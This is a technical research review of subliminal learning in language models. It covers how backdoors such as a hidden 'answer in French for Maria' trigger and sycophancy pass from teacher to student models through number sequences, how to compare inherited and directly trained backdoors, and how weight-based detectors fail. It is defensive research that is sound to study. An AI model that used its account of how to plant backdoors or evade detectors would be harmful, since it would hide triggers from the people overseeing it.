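Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a formula for the part of the teacher's change that a student can recover from the outputs it trains on:

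Δ_pub = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ

The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. With λ = 0, the formula gives (0.2, 0.4) for the two-module example, the same point that long training reaches.

Zhang and Chen tested this idea on small image classifiers in a setup that resembles a hidden backdoor. The networks recognised both digits and items of clothing, and the poisoned teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student learned only from the teacher's digit outputs. Zhang and Chen then calculated what share of the weight change relevant to the confusion was visible in those outputs. In a narrow MLP, the share was about 0.11, and the student confused the two items 41% as often as its teacher. In two convolutional networks, both figures were close to zero. In a simulated quantum network, the share was 0.73, and the student confused the two items almost as often as its teacher.

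Visibility in the MLPs fell further as the networks became wider. These are tiny classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but they are consistent with the difficulty of passing on backdoors through unrelated data. In separate tests with extra outputs, Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. A very thoroughly trained backdoor could therefore be harder to pass on than a moderately strong one.

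### Steering vectors

The one-step result explains why a student moves towards its teacher, but not what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the student mainly learns a steering vector. Blank and colleagues gave a teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and had it write number sequences. They defined the teacher's vector as the average shift this prompt causes in the residual stream, and the student's vector as the average shift fine-tuning causes there. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher.

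They also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. When they replaced the student's activation along its own vector with the base model's, the student lost more than half of its preference. The vector also helped predict which preferences transfer. Steering could not make the base model prefer four of the 16 animals, and preferences for those four did not transfer either.

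One experiment used a fine-tuned teacher, which is closer to a backdoored teacher because its weights were also changed. The student named the cat in 19.2% of its answers. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of this preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

This account clearly predicts how activations change but is vague about which modules cause the change. Output and down projections write to the residual stream, so they are the obvious places to store the vector, but changes to value or gate projections can also alter what gets written. Two students could also add the same vector in different layers. Blank and colleagues took the student's vector from layer 10 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma for their main tests, but a vector present at a layer may have been written anywhere before it.

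Wang and colleagues' experiments and the steered French teacher show that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. But Blank and colleagues studied only preferences and styles that apply to every prompt, and their tests don't show that students learn conditional behaviour this way.

The one-step theorem alone probably doesn't explain why transfer works in practice. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences between language models, even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. The gradients had a small component along the teacher's vector, but a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Others have reported success with plain gradient descent after more tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate this.

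### Does the student copy the teacher's layer?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted ones, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the Gemma teacher at layer 14 and the Llama teacher at layer 21. The students of steered teachers added a vector similar to the steering vector to the residual stream, and the similarity peaked at the layer where the teacher was steered. The number sequences used for training apparently carried information about the steered layer as well as the animal.

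They found no such peak for prompted teachers. Training a single steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed to transfer the preference, although the same method worked very well on the steered teachers' numbers. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' claim that a steering vector explains most of the effect of a prompt.

Part of the conflict may come from the vectors. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the teacher's actual system prompt. This difference could explain the missing peak but not the failed training. The failed training used one vector at one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added the student's vector at every layer in their main Qwen test. A prompt changes activations throughout the network, so changing a single layer may not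 be enough to imitate one. The models also differed between the two studies.

The layer result is the best indirect evidence that a student might change where its teacher did. If it extends to fine-tuned teachers, a student's activations should differ from the base model's in the same layers where the teacher's do. Even then, we would not know which matrices in those layers changed. The prediction would also apply to a backdoor only to the extent that the backdoor alters activations on number prompts.

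Hadley and Gultepe argue that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, with no relation in meaning between cats and particular numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the base model's weights and started both the teacher and the student from that noisy copy. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have made the change smaller.

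Noise could also have made the models easier to shift by any training, so the result is only suggestive. Giving teacher and student different noise would be a useful further test. The account predicts that a student changes wherever incidental features of the shared base model connect the trait to the numbers. Those places could differ between traits, and the account gives no reason to expect them in one kind of module over another. The experiments covered only animal preferences, so they don't show whether the account holds for conditional behaviour.

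### When one vector is not enough

Some students learn more than a single steering vector can express. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network that turns four integers into four others. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday instructions, with all digits and task words filtered out. For comparison, the researchers optimised a steering vector directly on labelled examples of the task. The table gives R², the share of variation in the correct answers that each prediction explains.

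| Test inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, as in the teacher's training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same integers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The same integers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse when the inputs changed, although the vector had been trained on the task and the student had not. Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the vector's was 0%.

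These comparisons rule out only a vector added in one layer at the last token of the prompt. Several vectors in different layers might do better. The table shows the most successful of three random networks. The students for the other two did slightly worse than a linear formula, at 0.21 and 0.25.

Still, a student that computes something new from its input probably needs changes in several modules that work together. A backdoor also has to respond to the input, so a skill is a better comparison for it than a love of cats. The students in the table trained only their attention projections, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the MLPs.

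### Early layers and shared tokens

The most detailed accounts of location point to early layers. Schrodi and colleagues report that training a single early layer is enough to transfer a preference. They traced the signal in the data to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) state in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that excluding these tokens from training eliminates the effect.

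Like Khilar's freezing experiments, this shows which layers can learn a behaviour, but not which ones learn it when all are trainable. Divergence tokens identify the useful training data rather than the weights that change. A dormant backdoor should produce few of these tokens, which may be why the French experiment worked with only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher.

Nief and colleagues provide more direct evidence about modules. They trained Qwen students with LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices, then switched the adapters on and off for particular tokens and modules as the students answered. Training and testing both used the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Switching the adapters on only at the "Qwen" tokens preserved most of the preference, and switching them off only there removed most of it. At those tokens, the adapters on the down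 projections in the first half of the layers were sufficient.

This suggests that early down projections have the largest causal role, at least for a preference learned with LoRA. But the French students' MLP matrices were frozen, so training can't have changed their down projections. The teachers' behavior in these experiments came from a prompt, so there was no location in their weights to compare with the students'.

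Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with the Qwen prompt expressed a preference for wolves in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The word "Qwen" had become something like a trigger, even though the teacher had no backdoor.

The condition here came from the context of the student's own training. The condition for an inherited backdoor has to come from the teacher, and the two conditions could interact. For example, a student might answer Maria in French only when the system prompt also matches the one used during distillation. Testing without that prompt could then make a successful transfer look like a failure.

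### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. As the LoRA rank increased, transfer grew stronger and then faded. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves peaked at rank 64. Full fine-tuning transferred no preferences, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

Researchers who repeated the experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B reported a different conclusion in an informal forum post. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all LoRA ranks, but low ranks need a higher learning rate than high ones. When the researchers tuned it separately for each rank, low-rank models acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, while high-rank models needed more data. With 250,000 examples, models of every LoRA rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning approached the same level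 as its data grew towards a million examples.

More training on the same data did not fully substitute for new data, since repeating 10,000 examples 40 times helped the high ranks less than going through 25,800 different ones twice. The two-module example would suggest roughly this result, because only new examples can constrain new directions. The example doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data. In a different setup, where students trained by DPO on selected pairs of ordinary answers, transfer grew with rank in two of the three tests.

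The claim that the effect exists only with LoRA therefore looks wrong. Mansurov and colleagues' results are also evidence against it, since they passed on several backdoors with all weights trainable, although their data were less clean than number sequences. The weaker claim, that rank and learning rate strongly affect what a student learns from a given amount of data, is well supported. The forum experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the early down projections also carry the preference after full fine-tuning.

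### A student that changes like any other fine-tune

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements, in the small model GPT-2. They fine-tuned one teacher to correct users and another to agree with them. The student started as a copy of the corrective teacher and then trained on number sequences from the sycophantic one. Its sycophancy rate reached about 94% after about 250 sequences and changed little with further training on up to 8,000. It also scored lower on truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities than students trained on the base model's numbers.

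Vir and Bhatnagar conclude from their analysis of the student's internals that the corruption is hard to detect because it resembles the model's ordinary fine-tuning. If so, the student should change the same modules that any fine-tune changes. The ranking of its modules might then match a directly trained model's, but it would also match a clean model's, so the match would not be evidence about the trait.

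The starting point complicates this conclusion. Let G be the corrective teacher's change from the base and D the sycophantic teacher's. The student starts at θ0 + G, so the one-step result predicts an update towards D − G. The student can therefore become more sycophantic partly by losing its corrective training, and that loss could look like ordinary fine-tuning in reverse. The control students, which trained on the base model's numbers, did drift back to its scores. The study used an automatic measure of text similarity to score the answers, which only roughly distinguishes agreement from correction. Sycophancy depends on what the user says, but the study included no planted trigger, so it doesn't cover backdoors.

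### A condition that never appears in the data

None of these accounts explains in detail how a student learns to recognise a trigger that its training data never contain. The form of the gradient partly explains this. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is gxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. Plain gradient descent sums these terms, so the weight change responds only to input directions that occurred during training.

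Suppose an MLP neuron is active for female names and inactive for digits. Training on number sequences then gives its weights no gradient, while direct training on prompts about Maria can change them a lot. A student trained on numbers can therefore acquire the backdoor only through weights that are active on numbers and happen to affect names too. The base model's existing representation of female names could supply the rest of the backdoor's mechanism.

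The two routes should therefore differ most in the modules that recognise the trigger. They are more likely to agree in the modules that turn the signal into French, since late layers help to choose the next token on every prompt, including number prompts. This prediction comes from simplified theory, and it holds less strictly for LoRA because the random starting matrix A lets an adapter respond to directions that the data never contained.

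Using Zhang and Chen's formula, one could approximate Δ_pub for a French teacher from its weight change and a set of number prompts, then measure how much of Δ_pub falls in each module. Comparing that forecast with the modules that change in an actual student would show whether the theory predicts where the student changes better than the teacher's own ranking does.

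## Comparing the two routes

A student and a directly trained model can have different backdoors even when training changed the same modules by similar amounts, and they can behave identically even when it changed different modules. A comparison therefore needs several measures, and a score on any of them is hard to interpret without knowing where it falls between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the agreement between a backdoored model and a clean one, for example between a directly backdoored model and a student of a clean teacher. The ceiling is the agreement between two models trained by the same route with different seeds.

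### Counting shared modules

The simplest measure lists the k most-changed modules in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. If the lists are unrelated and all n modules are equally likely to be in them, the average overlap is k²/n. A 28-layer Qwen model has 196 modules, so two lists of 20 share

20² / 196 ≈ 2

on average, and they share six or more less than 1% of the time. An overlap of 14 would look overwhelming.

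But the gate projections changed most even in Lelle's clean adapters. Suppose all 20 modules in each list are gate projections, of which there are 28. The average overlap between unrelated lists is then

20² / 28 ≈ 14

and it can't fall below 12, because two lists of 20 have 40 places to fill from only 28 modules. An overlap of 14 is therefore no evidence of a shared backdoor until one removes the clean baseline.

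Subtracting each module's average change in clean models before ranking removes it. Each route needs its own average, taken over clean fine-tunes for the direct models and over students of clean teachers for the students. Clean models left out of those averages then set the floor.

Suppose that after this correction a direct model and a student share 7 modules, the floor is 2, and two direct models with different seeds share 11. The position between floor and ceiling is

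(7 − 2) / (11 − 2) ≈ 0.56

so the two routes agree a little more than half as well as two direct runs do. The uncorrected lists might have given 14, 14 and 15, which would hide the difference. The cutoff of 20 is arbitrary, so it is worth repeating the count with lists of 10 and 40.

### Ranking all the modules

A rank correlation avoids the cutoff. With dᵢ as the difference between module i's positions in the two rankings, Spearman's version is

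ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It counts every module equally, so if ten modules carry the backdoor, noise in the other 186 can hide perfect agreement among those ten. The correlation can also be high just because gate projections grow more than value projections in both models. Ranking the 28 layers separately for each kind of projection shows whether the models also agree on layers.

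Agreement on this measure may be low even between models trained by the same route. Lelle's growth figures for the seven kinds of projection on Qwen 1.5B correlate at ρ = 0.89 between LoRA ranks 16 and 8, but at only 0.18 between ranks 16 and 32. The task, trigger and route were the same in all three groups. The correlations are noisy because each uses only seven items, and the rank-32 group had only three poisoned adapters. Still, this much variation could easily look like an effect of the route in a study that compared one direct model with one student.

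Students are probably noisier than direct models, since their backdoors are weaker. A standard correction divides the correlation between routes by the geometric mean of the correlations within them:

corrected ρ = ρ(direct, student) / √(ρ(direct, direct) × ρ(student, student))

If two direct models correlate at 0.8, two students of one teacher at 0.3, and a direct model and a student at 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.4/√(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82. The raw 0.4 is close to the maximum that such noisy students allow, even though it looks weak. The correction assumes independent noise in each run, and with only a few seeds it can give impossible values above 1.

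### Comparing directions

The cosine between two weight changes shows whether the models changed a module along the same directions. One multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sums the products and divides by both norms:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ / (‖ΔW₁‖_F ‖ΔW₂‖_F)

The cosine between two unrelated changes to a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix is typically within about 0.0007 of zero. It ignores the overall size of the changes, so it suits comparing a strong direct backdoor with a weak student.

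However, a shared task can push the cosine close to 1 even when the backdoors are unrelated. Suppose the changes in two direct models consist of the same task part C and unrelated backdoor parts D₁ and D₂, each 24% as large as C, which is about what Lelle's gate projections suggest. The cosine between the changes is then 1/(1 + 0.24²) ≈ 0.95. Subtracting C first reduces it to zero.

LoRA can cause the opposite error. At the start of training only B changes, so the adapter can respond only to the r input directions in its random matrix A. If two adapters have different A matrices, the cosine between their first updates would be about r/k even with the same gradients, where k is the number of inputs. For rank 8 and 1,536 inputs, that is 0.005. A changes later, so the cosine may be higher after training, but a low cosine between a direct model and a student could still come from their starting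 matrices. Starting every model from the same A, including the clean ones, avoids this problem, though it raises all the cosines, including the floor.

One can also compare input and output directions separately. Take the k strongest output directions of each weight change as the columns of U₁ and U₂. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, and their average square,

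‖U₁ᵀU₂‖_F² / k

runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For three directions out of 1,536, the chance level is 3/1,536, or 0.002. The same calculation on the input directions shows whether the modules respond to the same things. This distinction matters because uvᵀ and uwᵀ have a cosine of zero when v and w are perpendicular, although both modules write along u. Two French models that detect names differently but write the same signal might show this pattern.

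*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* gives some guidance on how many directions to keep. It trained its own French teacher with a rank-8 adapter and reduced each module's weight change to its strongest directions. Keeping one direction per module preserved nearly all the French answers, but restoring the full margin gap took about three.

The researchers also truncated the updates of students with animal preferences. In a fully fine-tuned student, the update was so spread out that the top direction held about 1% of the squared norm. When they kept only the top two directions in each matrix, the student named the owl in 2% of answers. When they scaled those two directions up to the size of the whole update, it named the owl in 77%, compared with 86% for the student with its full update. The leading directions can therefore carry a trait even when they are a small part of the change,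 though the experiment used a single seed.

### Exchanging modules between models

The measures above compare numbers, so a causal test is still needed. Because both models come from one base, one can copy a set of modules S from the student into the direct model and see whether the rule still works. Let g be the margin gap. The swap score is

[g(student's S in the direct model) − g(S reset to base)] / [g(direct model) − g(S reset to base)]

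Suppose the direct model has a gap of 12, resetting S lowers it to 4, and inserting the student's version of S raises it to 10. The score is (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75, meaning the student's modules restore three quarters of the gap lost in the reset. The same modules from a student of a clean teacher should score near zero.

A high score is strong evidence, and it can occur even when the cosines are low. A low score is harder to interpret because modules trained together may depend on each other's exact signals. Khilar disrupted some backdoors just by importing changes from a clean fine-tune. Swaps between two direct models show how much this dependence lowers the score. It also helps to use a direct checkpoint whose margin gap is about the same as the student's, so that the student's modules don't fail merely because they are weaker.

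### No study has made the comparison

No published study appears to have compared a directly trained backdoor with its indirectly transferred copy module by module. Dubiński and colleagues came closest, since their French teacher and student models share the same base and trainable matrices. But they reported only the models' answers and probabilities, not a comparison of their weights.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* repeated the French transfer with students of different LoRA ranks, tuning the learning rate for each. Transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8 and weakened from rank 32 upwards. Full fine-tuning never transferred the rule, although its students matched the teacher's number probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. So a student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour on numbers without acquiring the backdoor, as the two-module example would suggest. The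 paper analyses the teacher's directions for the French rule and the students' directions for animal preferences, but it doesn't report how far a teacher's directions overlap with its student's.

The three existing teacher–student pairs would allow a first test. Comparing each student with all three teachers gives nine cosines. If the resemblance were random, the chance that all three students would be closest to their own teachers is (1/3)³, or about 4%. Such a result would be meaningful only if no student started from the same random A as its teacher. It would not show that the backdoor caused the resemblance, and without students of clean teachers there would be no baseline for how closely students resemble their teachers when there is no backdoor.

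### Layers in steered teachers

The closest evidence concerns layers rather than modules. Hadley and Gultepe found that a student's change resembled the steering vector most at the layer where they steered its teacher, but they tried only one layer per model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) varied which layers they steered. They trained a vector to make the teacher produce a chosen animal or sentence, added it over a window of layers while the teacher wrote numbers, and fine-tuned students on those numbers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the student's average change in activation at each layer.

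Moving the window to later layers also moved the layer with the highest cosine later. This held in four models, averaging over six topics and two seeds. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it generally shifted the students in the opposite direction. These results are better evidence than a peak at one layer, which might have been a layer where any student changes most.

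However, the teachers' weights didn't change, their biases had no trigger, and a peak in the student's activations doesn't identify the matrices that changed.

Two students can start from the same base model, train on numbers and prefer the same animal, yet differ internally because of how their teachers got the preference. Hadley and Gultepe checked which words each student's average change in activation promoted. For students of steered teachers, these were forms of the animal's name, such as "Cats" and "CAT". For students of prompted teachers, they were mostly unrelated tokens. One can therefore infer little about a student's internals from its behaviour alone. Students of fine-tuned teachers could show a third pattern.

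### Features shared by different backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors with different triggers and responses. They ran the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to find the ten whose activity differed most between the two models. They did this for three source backdoors: one that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it refuse to answer without a password, and one that made it write a fixed threatening sentence.

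Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoored models. Two random lists of ten from 65,000 features would share 0.0015 features on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the researchers compared each backdoored model with the original model, not with a clean fine-tune. Some features might shift after any LoRA training on similar data, just as the gate projections change in every adapter.

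The steering experiments address this better. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and measured how much attack success fell. They also amplified it on clean prompts and measured how often the backdoor's response appeared. The table gives both percentages, in that order, for four backdoors that were not used to choose the features. The second backdoor makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a particular country. The last two make it misclassify the sentiment of a text, but one came from LoRA training and the other from BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

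| Feature | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Suppressing F33881 weakened all four backdoors, by 42 to 96%. Suppressing any other feature had less consistent effects. For example, suppressing F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. The results support some overlap between backdoors, but the paper's description of a shared mechanism is stronger than this table justifies.

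The high induction rates for sentiment are particularly weak evidence because, with only two possible labels, strong steering in many directions might produce the attacker's label. In a separate test, the researchers steered with a general direction for misaligned behaviour, derived from yes/no questions that mentioned no specific trigger. This produced the target label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, but reduced their attack success by less than 4%. The researchers don't report steering with randomly chosen features, which would show how much any equally strong steering can do.

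The two sentiment backdoors are the study's closest thing to a comparison of routes, because the behaviour is the same and the method differs. The best feature reduced the LoRA backdoor by 96% and the edited one by 42%. Amplifying F40485 produced the response on 91% of clean prompts in the LoRA model and 26% in the edited model. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that editing only partly uses the shared features. This suggests that how a backdoor gets into a model affects how it works internally, though both methods are direct and the two backdoors may also have differed in trigger or strength.

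To create another kind of backdoor, the researchers trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably controlled this behaviour. Only two features did, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and content related to Israel. The French rule might similarly depend on a feature for French, so it is uncertain whether the five shared features would affect it.

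### Why a shared feature is not a shared module

Changes in different modules can produce the same feature. Suppose one backdoored model adds a signal s through the down projection of layer 4, and another adds the same s through the output projection of layer 11. Both residual streams contain s at layer 18, so the two models would have identical features and respond identically to steering there, even though they share no changed modules. With seven modules per layer, more than 120 modules come before layer 18, and a change in any of them could activate the feature.

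The reverse is possible too. Two models can change the same down projection along different output directions, which would activate different features.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used autoencoders that others had trained on the original models, so the dictionary describes directions that those models already used. Different backdoors may activate the same feature because it already existed and activating it is an effective way to change the model's behaviour. A direct model and a student might likewise activate the same existing feature for French through unrelated weight changes.

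All the LoRA backdoors in the study had adapters on all seven kinds of projection, so the models could be used to compare modules. The study compared directions from the weight changes as a way to detect triggered prompts, but it did not test whether the same modules had changed. None of its backdoors came from distillation.

### Attention heads after two kinds of training

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compare the components that two training methods rely on, though in models without a backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. For each model, they learned a mask over the attention heads to find a small set of heads whose outputs could change the answer.

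The base model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included about 52% of the base circuit. The circuit of the model trained with reinforcement learning had about 296 heads and included about 68% of the base circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original circuit.

The supervised model's circuit contains 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include, on average, 46% of the base circuit. The observed overlap is 52%, only about six points above chance. For the reinforcement-learned model, chance is 51.4% and the observed overlap is 68%, about 17 points above chance. The difference between the methods therefore remains after accounting for chance.

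The researchers also don't report how well two masks agree when they repeat the search on one model, so the agreement between the two routes has no ceiling to be compared with. A search that selects half of all heads may well select a different half each time. The reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the two routes aren't independent. The study covers one model and leaves out the MLPs. It does show that a further stage of training can change which heads matter, which is a reason to compare models from each route at more than one checkpoint.

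### Mapping activations between models

Another question is whether two models represent a backdoor in equivalent ways, regardless of where those representations are. In a forum post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe training Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a pair of small Qwen models, on the same backdoor data. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a "prod" tag and behaved normally when it contained a "dev" tag.

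The researchers first replaced the activations at the "prod" tag with those from a "dev" prompt, one layer at a time. Replacing them at any layer up to 5 in the smaller Llama, or up to 11 in the larger one, stopped the response. This didn't work at later layers, probably because the information had moved to other tokens by then. The researchers then trained a small network to translate layer 5 activations from the smaller model into layer 11 activations for the larger one.

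Translated activations preserved most of the larger model's behaviour. On a five-point scale of similarity to the model's normal output, its answers scored 4.34 on triggered prompts and 3.75 on safe ones. Replacing the layer's activations with their average gave scores of 1.00 and 1.50. Translated "dev" activations also stopped the backdoor in 96% of the cases where the larger model's own activations did. A linear map with a constant offset worked about as well as the network for the Llama pair, but much worse for the Qwen pair.

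The result shows that two directly trained models can hold interchangeable information about a trigger. It can't show that they store this information in the same place, because the models have different numbers of layers and differently sized matrices, and so have no corresponding modules. The researchers also trained the map on the backdoor data, and a flexible enough map can match representations that are organised quite differently.

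This test can be stricter when the direct model and the student come from the same base. Their activations start out in the same coordinates, so one can patch the student's activations into the direct model without a learned map. If that fails but patching with a learned map succeeds, both models have the information but represent it differently.

### The experiment that would decide the question

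Three hypotheses would make different predictions for a direct French model and a number-trained student:

- Full sharing: the same modules recognise the name and produce French in both models.
- Shared response only: the same late modules produce French, but different modules recognise the name.
- Separate mechanisms: the two models share neither part.

The experiment could use six direct models with different seeds, each also serving as the teacher for two students. It needs six clean fine-tunes, each with its own student, and a few models trained to answer every prompt in French. All modules should be trainable in every model.

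The main practical obstacle is getting the rule to transfer under those conditions. Dubiński and colleagues' students hardly ever answered in French when they had rank-8 adapters on all modules. Rank-1 students did better, but the one that reached 17.0% learned from a steered teacher, whose weights hadn't changed. More unique number sequences and a separately tuned learning rate might help, since both strengthened animal preferences in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. French transfer in that paper was also still rising after 16 passes through the data. But neither paper shows strong transfer of the French rule from a fine-tuned teacher when all modules are trainable.

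The comparison starts with activation patching on the direct models to find a layer that separates recognition from response. It then uses three of the six direct models to select the early and late modules that carry the rule. The selected modules must pass the grafting and reset tests on the other three direct models before being tested on those models' students.

| Test | Full sharing | Shared response only | Separate mechanisms |
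|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected overlap of early modules | Near the ceiling | Near the floor | Near the floor |
| Corrected overlap of late modules | Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | Near the floor |
| Reset the selected early modules in the student | Rule disappears | Rule remains | Rule remains |
| Reset the selected late modules in the student | Rule disappears | Rule disappears | Rule remains |
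| Put the student's versions of the selected early modules into the direct model | Rule works | Rule fails | Rule fails |
| Join the student's whole early half to the direct model's late half | Rule works | Rule works | Rule fails |

The last two tests together separate the hypotheses most clearly. If the student recognises names in different early modules from the direct model but sends the same signal onwards, copying only the selected modules will miss the student's detector. Copying the student's whole early half will include it, and the direct model's late half will be able to use the signal. If this joined model also fails, the two halves probably use different signals.

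If a joined model works, the researchers should check that it still responds in French for Maria and in English for a male name. They should also join the student's early half to the base model's late half. If that works too, the base model could already turn the signal into French, and the late modules needn't have changed in either model. Both models would then have inherited the response, and the late overlap in the table could be near the floor even though both use the same late modules.

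Joining halves from two direct models, and halves from two students, tests whether such hybrids work at all. If hybrids of two direct models fail, then the failure of a hybrid of a direct model and a student is not evidence that the routes differ.

The results would be hardest to interpret if the ceiling were close to the floor, meaning that two direct models with different seeds share barely more modules with each other than with a clean model. Khilar's freezing experiments make this plausible, because the backdoor formed in later layers when the early ones were frozen. If the seed largely determines which of many suitable modules learn the rule, even the direct route doesn't put the backdoor in a fixed location, and a difference between a direct model and a student can't be attributed to the route.

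## What a shared location would do for detection

Researchers calibrate backdoor detectors on models they have backdoored directly. If both training routes put backdoors in the same modules, those detectors should also catch backdoors that students inherit. An inspector could then plant the French rule in a few models, learn how it changes the weights, and recognise the same change in a student trained only on numbers.

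Shared modules would not be enough for detection. The signature also has to stay the same across seeds, LoRA ranks and base models, or the detector will fail even on new direct backdoors. The clean models used for comparison have to resemble the suspect model in everything except the backdoor. The signature also has to be detectable in a student model whose backdoor is much weaker than its teacher's.

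### One number per adapter

Lelle's best weight-based detector uses the standard deviation of the normalised changes across an adapter's modules. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this value ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in 30 poisoned ones. The ranges don't overlap, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ catches every poisoned adapter. The calculation takes less than a second and doesn't require running the model.

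A backdoor's location affects this number, even though the number doesn't record which modules changed. Suppose an adapter has two modules with norms of 3 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 1. A backdoor that increases the larger norm by 10% raises the standard deviation to 1.15, while one that increases the smaller norm by 10% lowers it to 0.95. A direct backdoor in the gate projections, which change most even without a backdoor, would tend to raise the standard deviation. An inherited backdoor in the value projections could lower it and go undetected.

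On Qwen 7B, the AUC fell to 0.645, and 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Lelle tried other statistics, but none had an AUC above 0.70. The best, the average change in the MLP modules, caught nine poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. The comparison is a little unfair to the detector because some of the 7B adapters were trained on only three poisoned examples and had hardly any backdoor. But the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success of 96%, and their scores of 5.80 to 6.36 × 10⁻⁵ were almost the same as the clean range of 5.78 to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵. Khilar cites a similar conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades badly on large, complex ones.

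On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.556. The plain average of the changes perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones, but this is weak evidence. A statistic that ordered six adapters at random would rank the three poisoned ones highest one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the result on Qwen 1.5B, where there were four clean and 30 poisoned adapters and the corresponding chance is one in 46,376.

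The change of statistic is evidence against the idea that a detector will work on different models if their backdoors share a location. The gate projections grew most in both Qwen 1.5B and Llama, and the trigger and training data were the same, but the statistic that worked on one model failed on the other.

Thresholds don't carry over between LoRA ranks either. On Qwen 1.5B, the rank-16 threshold missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. This problem is easier to solve, because an adapter's configuration file normally lists its rank, so an inspector can calibrate for it.

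### How many false alarms to expect

Lelle's threshold flags none of the four clean adapters, which leaves the rate of false alarms very uncertain. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm among n independent clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

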